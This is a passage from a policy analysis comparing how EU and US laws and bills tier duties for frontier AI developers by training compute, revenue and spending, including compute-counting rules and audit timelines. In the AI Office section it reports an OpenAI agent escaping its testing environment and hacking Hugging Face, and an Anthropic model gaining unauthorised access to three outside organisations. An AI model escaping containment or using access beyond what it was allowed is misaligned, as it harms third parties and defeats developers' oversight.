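The lower threshold helps to decide which models count as general-purpose. The Act defines these models in words, and the European Commission's guidelines add a figure of 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The figure is indicative, so a model trained with more compute would not normally count if it can only transcribe speech. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 10 billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training data.

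The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) itself sets the higher threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of serious harm across the EU. The example model from earlier, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls between the two thresholds. It would exceed the higher one if it were trained on 17 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion.

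| Training compute | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Below 10²³ FLOP | Usually nothing under these rules |
| 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Keep technical documents for the authorities; give information to companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | All of the above, and also test the model, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against hacking and theft |

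Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the first two duties in the middle row, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. The Act has no revenue or spending test, so it does not single out large frontier developers for further duties. Nor does it require outside evaluations, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

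### Contesting the presumption, and designation below it

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

When it notifies the Commission, a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, but the training goes badly and the result is no more capable than models trained with a tenth of the compute. The company could submit its test results and argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the heavier duties stay in place if the Commission finds the evidence too weak.

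The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's number of parameters, training data, kinds of input and output, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and used by 25,000 European businesses would therefore be a plausible candidate for designation, although reach is only one criterion. Its developer could ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it had new reasons.

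### When each duty starts

The table shows the AI Act's main dates before and after *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "digital omnibus" on AI, changed them.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from December 2026 |
| General-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 | August 2025 | Unchanged |
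| Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

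Developers of new general-purpose models had legal duties for a year before the Commission could fine them for a breach. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, recalls that the supervisor was very cooperative during that period. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the start of enforcement as the end of this grace period. The year gave both sides some of the benefits of a staged start while letting everyone start at the same time, because developers could prepare their documents as the supervisor recruited staff.

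Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and order a developer to reduce risks. *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Two models released a month apart

The later deadline for models already on the market depends on when the model was released, not on the size of the developer. Suppose a large company released a model on 15 July 2025 and a start-up released one on 15 August 2025, each trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The large company has until 2 August 2027 to comply, the date EUbusiness gives for all models on the market before 2 August 2025. The start-up had to meet every duty from the day it released its model, and the Commission has been able to fine it since August 2026.

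The start-up therefore had almost two years less to comply because it released its model a month later. If it had released first, it would have had the extra time instead of the large company. But only companies already in the market by mid-2025 had older models that qualified for the extra time, so in practice the rule probably helped established developers more than new ones. The British pensions timetable did the opposite, giving the newest employers the latest dates.

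Treating older models differently is reasonable, because a developer can record its training data fairly easily as it goes along but may struggle to reconstruct the records afterwards. The advantage for older models also fades as developers replace them. Any new model the large company releases must comply immediately, and if the company retires its July 2025 model before August 2027, that model will never have to comply. However, the rule may give developers a small incentive to keep an old model on sale for longer.

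### What the 2026 law delayed

The omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses by 16 months and those on high-risk AI in products by 12 months. High-risk uses include helping to decide who gets a job or a public benefit. The Commission had proposed making the delay depend on when technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around.

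They justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards were late and that many national authorities were not yet in place. The problem of companies lacking finished standards to follow resembles the British concern that small employers would find no pension scheme willing to take them, but the EU gave companies of every size the same extra time.

The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. Some companies had presumably paid to prepare for August, but their duties still have a start date, unlike most of the later duties in sustainability reporting.

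One smaller change gave companies four more months to mark images, sound or text as artificial if their AI systems were already generating such output. Another, which applies from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The law rolled back almost nothing already in force. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that it rolled back nothing, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that it softened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support this.

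The duties on general-purpose models may have survived partly because developers had already paid to comply with them. Developers also had detailed guidance, which companies with high-risk systems lacked. With only one case, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

### What relief smaller companies get

The omnibus gave "small mid-caps", which have up to about 750 staff, several reliefs previously reserved for small and medium-sized companies. They can use a simplified form for their technical documents, run a quality management system in proportion to their size, and get priority access to official test environments. But these reliefs concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, so they do little for a small company that trains a general-purpose model.

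For a start-up with an annual turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine could be 100 times as high under the rules on general-purpose models as under those on high-risk systems. If it breaks a rule on high-risk systems, the maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover, which is €150,000. If it breaks a rule on general-purpose models, the maximum is the higher of the two, which is €15 million, or three times its turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose anything close to €15 million, but the Act does not guarantee the start-up a lower maximum.

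A small developer's main protection from the Act's testing and risk-assessment duties is that it may not be able to afford 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. If it can, it must meet the same duties as the largest companies. However, the Act says reporting under its codes of practice should reflect differences in size, which may reduce the paperwork somewhat.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet duties that the Act states only in general terms. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

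Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that does not sign still has the same duties, but must show in some other way that it meets them.

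Developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission judges it adequate, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they have complied. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to give such codes formal EU-wide approval and instead requires it to publish its assessment of them.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their heavier duties. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other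 developers' models.

The pressure on it grew that summer when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

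The Office considered the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient, so it then sent them requests about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, while the OpenAI incident began during the company's own testing.

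The Office acted quickly, but its known actions are mostly questions and warnings, and it has few staff to do more. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Pour Demain study, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By October, the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resources of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

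The omnibus extended the Office's supervision to many AI systems that developers build on their own models, and to those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The law requires the Office to have adequate resources but does not set a number of staff.

The AI Office oversees only a few dozen companies, so staggering their start dates would save it much less work than staggering employers' dates saved the British Pensions Regulator. The Office is short of people who can test advanced models, and the largest developers, who would come first in any staged start, probably need the most testing.

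### Whether 10²⁵ FLOP is too low

The threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP since EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, while models have grown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training compute for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. If that pace has continued since the agreement, the largest training runs are now about 64 times as big as they were then. A threshold meant for the few most advanced models therefore covers a growing number of ordinary ones.

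Suppose a mid-sized developer trained its best model with 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2025 and doubles its compute every six months. It would pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about September 2026, even if it gained no ground on the leading companies. A fixed threshold therefore works a little like a staged start, because the biggest developers pass it first and smaller ones follow. But unlike a British employer in the pensions rollout, the developer has no staging date to look up. Its heavier duties begin whenever it trains a large enough model, whether or not the AI Office has the staff to supervise it.

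Defenders of the threshold reply that the Commission can designate models and amend the number, but these powers solve different problems. Designation is useful when a model is dangerous but took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains several ways to build such a model, including letting it do more computing each time it answers a question. Designation can only add models to the list, so it doesn't help a developer whose model is above the threshold and no longer remarkable. That developer can contest the presumption, but the Act treats success as exceptional, so this is a poor way to exempt a whole generation of models.

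The Commission can amend the threshold when it becomes outdated, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for longer. By comparison, the omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law. However, the Act sets no formula or timetable for updates, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in September 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force.

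Even Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari credits with the most technically detailed defence of the threshold, recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. If compute keeps doubling every six months, a tenfold increase would offset only about 20 months of growth, so the periodic review is more important than the new number.

There are also good reasons not to raise the threshold too far. The presumption saves the AI Office from proving that each model is risky. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the Office would have to investigate and designate any dangerous model below it individually, which would be difficult with 36 evaluators. But a low threshold gives those evaluators more notifications and risk assessments to read.

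The critics seem to be right that the compute threshold is becoming outdated, but the Commission can already update it without a new law. An annual review on a fixed date would make the Commission more likely to do so, and would give smaller developers some warning of when the heavier duties might apply to them.

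## US laws and bills that tier duties by developer size

American lawmakers have mostly set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Unlike the EU, they also sort developers above the threshold by revenue or spending. In California, a start-up that trains a model above the threshold therefore has fewer duties than a rich company that trains the same model.

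Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind. The Trump administration has made winning the AI race its priority and has tried to remove rules it considers burdensome, but CSIS notes that the states kept legislating anyway. Three of them, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. (AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, is a think tank in Washington.)

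### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
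|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new model | Yes, with basic facts such as intended uses | Yes, and also summarise the risk assessments |
| Report serious safety incidents to the state | Yes, usually within 15 days | Yes, usually within 15 days |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally | No | Yes, usually every three months |
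| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to publish a report on each new model, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers (last row). The smaller developer therefore risks much less if its report is late or missing.

Both groups' duties began on the same day. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 will become a large frontier developer at the start of 2028, but one whose revenue stays at $400 million will never have to publish a framework.

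The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with the wording of California's SB 53, according to *We're in the dumbest timeline* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. The final law uses SB 53's $500 million revenue test and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is stricter than SB 53 in some respects, such as giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

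Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026. Its main addition is a requirement for independent audits, which neither of the other states has, according to *A view from DC* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Under the California law, a large developer must follow its own framework, but no outsider has to check that it does.

### What California's lawmakers gave up

California had tried to pass a stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and, from 2026, hire outside auditors.

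Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He thought a law based on size could give the public a false sense of security.

This is a reasonable objection to any compute threshold, because developers can make a model more capable without more training compute. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP figure. So the threshold was probably not his only reason for the veto, and he may have minded it less in a law that mainly requires companies to publish information.

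His objection is also stronger against a permanent exemption than against a staged start, which would reach the small developers after a few years.

Earlier versions of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, set a lower revenue threshold, and let California's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Before passing the bill, lawmakers dropped the audits, raised the threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power. They instead asked the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, which only the legislature can adopt.

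The audits were the only part of the bill with a distant start date, which made them easy to cancel, like the later stages of EU sustainability reporting. It is hard to know how much this mattered in the negotiations. The bill delayed the audits to 2030 because few people could do the work, and the delay may have made them look less urgent.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the way California carries out SB 53 matters beyond the state. California's choices about the law's content matter elsewhere too, since New York copied most of the text within months. But Illinois required the audits less than a year after California had dropped them, so it did not treat SB 53 as the limit of what was possible.

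### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed design for sorting developers by size. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

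A June draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, much like the state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text replaced this threshold with three tiers and added a measure of spending. Revenue and spending both cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

| Tier in the July 2026 text | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
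|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government; report on the risks of internal use, usually every three months |
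| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer must meet all those in the right-hand column. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier would contain roughly five companies.

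The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold includes compute used for any later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it would become a frontier developer partway through the fine-tuning.

Some of the bill applies to frontier developers of any size. The Secretary of Commerce could order any of them to stop developing, releasing or using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone build a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. According to the *Section-by-Section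 Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

The maximum penalty for most violations is also the same in every tier, at $1 million a day. A frontier developer that published a model report 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million, whatever its size. In this respect the bill is harsher on small developers than California's law is.

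### Three developers in the tiers

Suppose three companies have each used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. One is a cloud computing company that sells AI to millions of businesses. Another is a start-up that sells a programming assistant. The third is a research lab that has raised billions from investors and does not plan to sell anything until it has built a much more capable system.

| | Cloud company | Programming start-up | Research lab |
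|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $40 billion | $250 million | None |
| Revenue over 36 months | $100 billion | $400 million | None |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $90 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Tier under the July FRONTIER Act | Very large | Large | Frontier developer |
| Tier under SB 53 | Large | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

The start-up would have more duties under the federal bill than it does under California's SB 53. Its revenue is half of what SB 53 requires for the higher tier, but eight times the federal bill's $50 million minimum, and it spends more than enough on AI for the federal bill to cover it. The bill would require it to publish a framework and pay for an audit each year.

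The research lab is a serious problem for the design. It has spent four times as much as the start-up, and more than the top tier's $10 billion, but it has no revenue. It stays in the bottom tier because a developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher one. It would have to report on a new model only when it released one, so until then its main duty would be to report incidents.

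Exempting this lab makes little sense if drafters wanted to spare companies that could not afford to comply, because it spends an average of $4 billion a year and could easily pay an auditor. Drafters may instead have assumed that a company without customers could do little harm, but that is hard to square with the bill's treatment of models as potentially dangerous before release. It requires large developers to report every three months on the risks of using their models internally. This lab would be exempt from that report, although it uses its models only internally.

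The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order against the lab, but would first have to know that one was needed. A large developer's regular reports might give some warning, whereas the lab would only have to report an incident after it happened.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York first passed would have put the lab under its full set of duties, because its size test was based on spending on computing. The federal bill could do the same by dropping its revenue test and keeping its spending test. Keeping only the revenue test would work badly, because it would leave the lab out and give the heaviest duties to any company with $5 billion in sales that had trained a single frontier model.

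The lab's position would change once it began selling. The bill checks each developer's figures on the first day of every month. If the lab's revenue over the previous 36 months first passed $50 million on 1 June, it would have 90 days, until 30 August, to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. That is much less notice than most British employers had of their staging dates, although the lab could see its revenue nearing the threshold.

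### When each duty would begin

If a bill with the July text became law on 1 March 2027, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. These would cover what a safety framework must contain, how verification organisations get a licence, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to need a new report or a public explanation.

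| Date | What would begin |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Reports on new models, for all frontier developers |
| 28 August 2027 | The deadline for the three sets of rules and for a channel to report incidents |
| 1 March 2028 | Frameworks, auditors and registration, for large and very large developers |
| One year after the first suitable licence | Independent verification, for very large developers |

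(The bill gives no separate start date for the reports on new models, so they would presumably begin at once.)

The start dates here depend on the duty. The lightest duties start first and apply to everyone, while the heaviest start last and apply only to the biggest companies. Unlike a small employer in the pensions rollout, the programming start-up would have to publish its framework on the same day as the cloud company and would need a verification organisation only if it grew into the top tier.

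The bill handles delays inconsistently. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody until 2029, the deadline for verification would move back too. But if the rules on frameworks came out in February 2028 instead of August 2027, developers would still have to publish compliant frameworks on 1 March. Such a delay could easily happen, since late standards were one of the EU's reasons for postponing its rules on high-risk AI.

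### What the outside verifiers would do

A large developer's auditor would check whether the developer has followed its own framework, while a very large developer's verification organisation would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test each model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but only with questions in English. If the developer ran those tests, the auditor would report that it had complied. But the verification organisation could conclude that English-only tests were inadequate and recommend testing in other languages too.

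The standard for "good enough" is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verification organisation has to report on this at least every six months. If a report delivered on 1 June recommends changes, the developer has until 15 June to say in writing what it will do. The organisation then has a week to say whether it thinks that is enough. By 1 July, the developer must send the government a summary with that opinion and publish the original report with trade secrets and security details removed.

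The organisation cannot stop a model itself. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it leaves the technical standards to these organisations instead of writing them into law. Methods for testing AI change quickly, and a method fixed by Congress in 2027 might be useless by 2029. The weakness is that a developer chooses and pays the organisation that judges it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an organisation's licence if it lost its independence or had approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected.

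The bill makes the organisation immune from lawsuits by people harmed by an approved model, unless its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might be willing to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But the immunity also removes one reason to be careful, so how careful organisations were would depend heavily on how readily the Under Secretary revoked licences.

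There may also be too few verification organisations. The one-year wait for verification begins when the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation "with capacity to accept an engagement". Read literally, a single organisation with room for one client would start the wait for all five or so very large developers. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether there were enough organisations, but a shortage would not extend the deadline. The British government took more care to avoid a shortage of pension providers when it created NEST.

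### A threshold that can only rise

The July text lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The bill directs the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to take account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. If ordinary, harmless models come to need more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold should rise. If better algorithms let a developer match today's most dangerous model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold should fall, but only Congress could lower it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 would then apply in full. The bill also has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

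One advantage of the bill is that expanding a tier would take a new Act, so a small developer can be sure that officials won't suddenly bring it under the law. It could still cross the threshold by training bigger models, as more developers will if computing keeps getting cheaper. But officials could shrink each tier by regulation. The EU at least needed a vote in Parliament before it could exempt most companies from sustainability reporting.

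### The December bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial proposals to consider. Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

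| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a model needs before release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Must meet government safety standards |

Obernolte led the July version with Trahan but is not formally a sponsor of the revised one, although the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act draft is therefore the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

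None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. This change would have mattered to developers that the state and federal tests classify differently. For example, a developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million of AI spending over 36 months is a large frontier developer in California and has to publish a framework. Under the July bill, it would spend too little to leave the bottom tier, so its duties would have shrunk if the bill had displaced SB 53.

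The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most power. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger protections.

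Its timetable is slower. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after the bill became law. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, because AI is advancing so quickly. If training compute for the most advanced models keeps doubling every six months, it would grow eightfold in that time.

Some delay is hard to avoid because the government would have to write evaluation standards and hire evaluators who understand these models. The EU's AI Office is already short of such people. But the bill could start with the few leading developers. CAISI could send its first evaluators to two or three companies after six months and to the rest by month eighteen. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft instead delays most measures for the full period.

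### Anthropic's draft and the lower threshold

Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, had been showing lawmakers its own bill. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026. The bill's compute threshold was 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the EU's. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to it.

AI safety advocates made the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

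The two criticisms are compatible, because a bill can cover many developers while requiring little of them. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover companies that the state laws leave out, including some fairly small ones as training gets cheaper. The effect on them would depend on what the bill required. Publishing a short report on each model would be a light burden even for a start-up, but paying for continuous outside assessment could put a small company at a serious disadvantage against Anthropic and the other large developers, which can spread the cost over far more revenue.

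A good second test of size therefore matters more in a bill with a low compute threshold than in one with a high threshold. Such a bill could also give smaller companies later start dates, which would let lawmakers cover them without making them compete with larger ones for the same few auditors in the first year.

### Waiting for auditors

The Trump administration has moved faster on audits than any of these bills would. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026, a White House task force known as the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A year earlier, California had dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030.

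Auditors are scarce, so a single deadline for all frontier developers could cause a rush to hire them, even though there are far fewer developers than the million small employers that worried British ministers. A developer with only a few weeks to find an auditor will probably hire whoever is available, and the richest companies can outbid the rest. A single date is easy to understand and can ensure that every developer has an auditor by January, but it can't ensure that the auditors have enough staff to do the job well.

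A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposes a more gradual approach, bringing in outside verifiers in three phases as their capacity grows. This is closer to the reasoning behind the pensions timetable than anything in the bills, because the pace depends on how much work the people running the system can take on. But without a staging date, a developer waiting for verifiers may not know when its turn will come. Tying the phases to capacity also gives developers that dislike the duty a reason not to help the verifiers grow.

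None of the deadline, the blueprint, the state laws and the July FRONTIER Act staggers dates by developer size. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all give smaller developers lighter duties for as long as they stay small. If the programming start-up still had $400 million in revenue over 36 months in 2035, SB 53 would still not require it to publish a framework, and the FRONTIER Act would still not require it to have a verification organisation. By contrast, the café with four staff came under the full pension duty even though it had not grown.

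## Headcount and training compute as measures of size

British ministers grouped employers by the number of people on the payroll, while AI lawmakers group developers mainly by training compute. Both figures tend to rise as a company grows, but they indicate different things.

Payroll size showed roughly how many workers would gain when an employer started enrolling staff. It also showed how well the employer could cope, since a firm with 3,000 staff has a personnel department, unlike a café. It did not affect how much each worker lost by waiting, so a café worker and a supermarket worker on the same pay lost the same amount for each year of delay.

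Lawmakers use training compute as a sign of how dangerous a model might be. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer employs 50 people or 50,000. Giving the smaller developer an extra three years to comply is therefore safe only if its models are less capable, and lower training compute is the main evidence lawmakers have for that.

Training compute is a looser guide than headcount to what a company can afford. Training runs are expensive, so any company above the threshold has had a lot of money at some point. But a technology giant that spent a week's profit on a run could easily pay for an annual audit, while a start-up that spent nearly all its money on a run of the same size would struggle to. The revenue and spending tests in American laws and bills are meant to distinguish between such companies.

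### What counts towards the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the EU's rules for counting training compute. A developer can use the earlier rule of thumb, six times parameters times tokens, or multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of top speed, perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below the American threshold.

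The European Commission accepts any method for estimating training compute that is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might really have taken 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

Deciding which computing to count towards a model is harder, because developers now do much more than one long training run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Many developers also train on synthetic data, which is text or images produced by another AI model.

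| Computing | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Updating the model during reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Training a separate model to score its answers | No |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including data the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
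| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety tests | No |

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count because the model may produce hundreds of attempts for every update. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so the attempts presumably count too, but the list of examples doesn't mention them.

How to count distillation is more contentious. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count everything they spend on a project, including spending on teacher models and abandoned versions. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. They say this figure omitted the cost of the more powerful model V3 had learned from.

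Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and never releases it. The developer then uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate training text with the teacher and 4 × 10²⁴ to train a small model on that text. The EU's rules count 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the small model, so it is not presumed to pose systemic risk. Casper and colleagues' rules also include the teacher's training, which brings the total to 2.5 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. Their approach seems better for judging danger, since the small model gets much of its ability from the teacher, but it is harder to apply when one teacher has helped to train ten models.

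Casper and colleagues allow two exclusions. Developers could leave out work that only reduces risks to society, so that the law doesn't discourage it, and the compute behind models and data that others have released freely. They would still have to count anything they had released themselves in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero.

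The EU applies a separate test to companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. Such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning. This spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for their own use, but fine-tuning well below that threshold can also change what a model can do.

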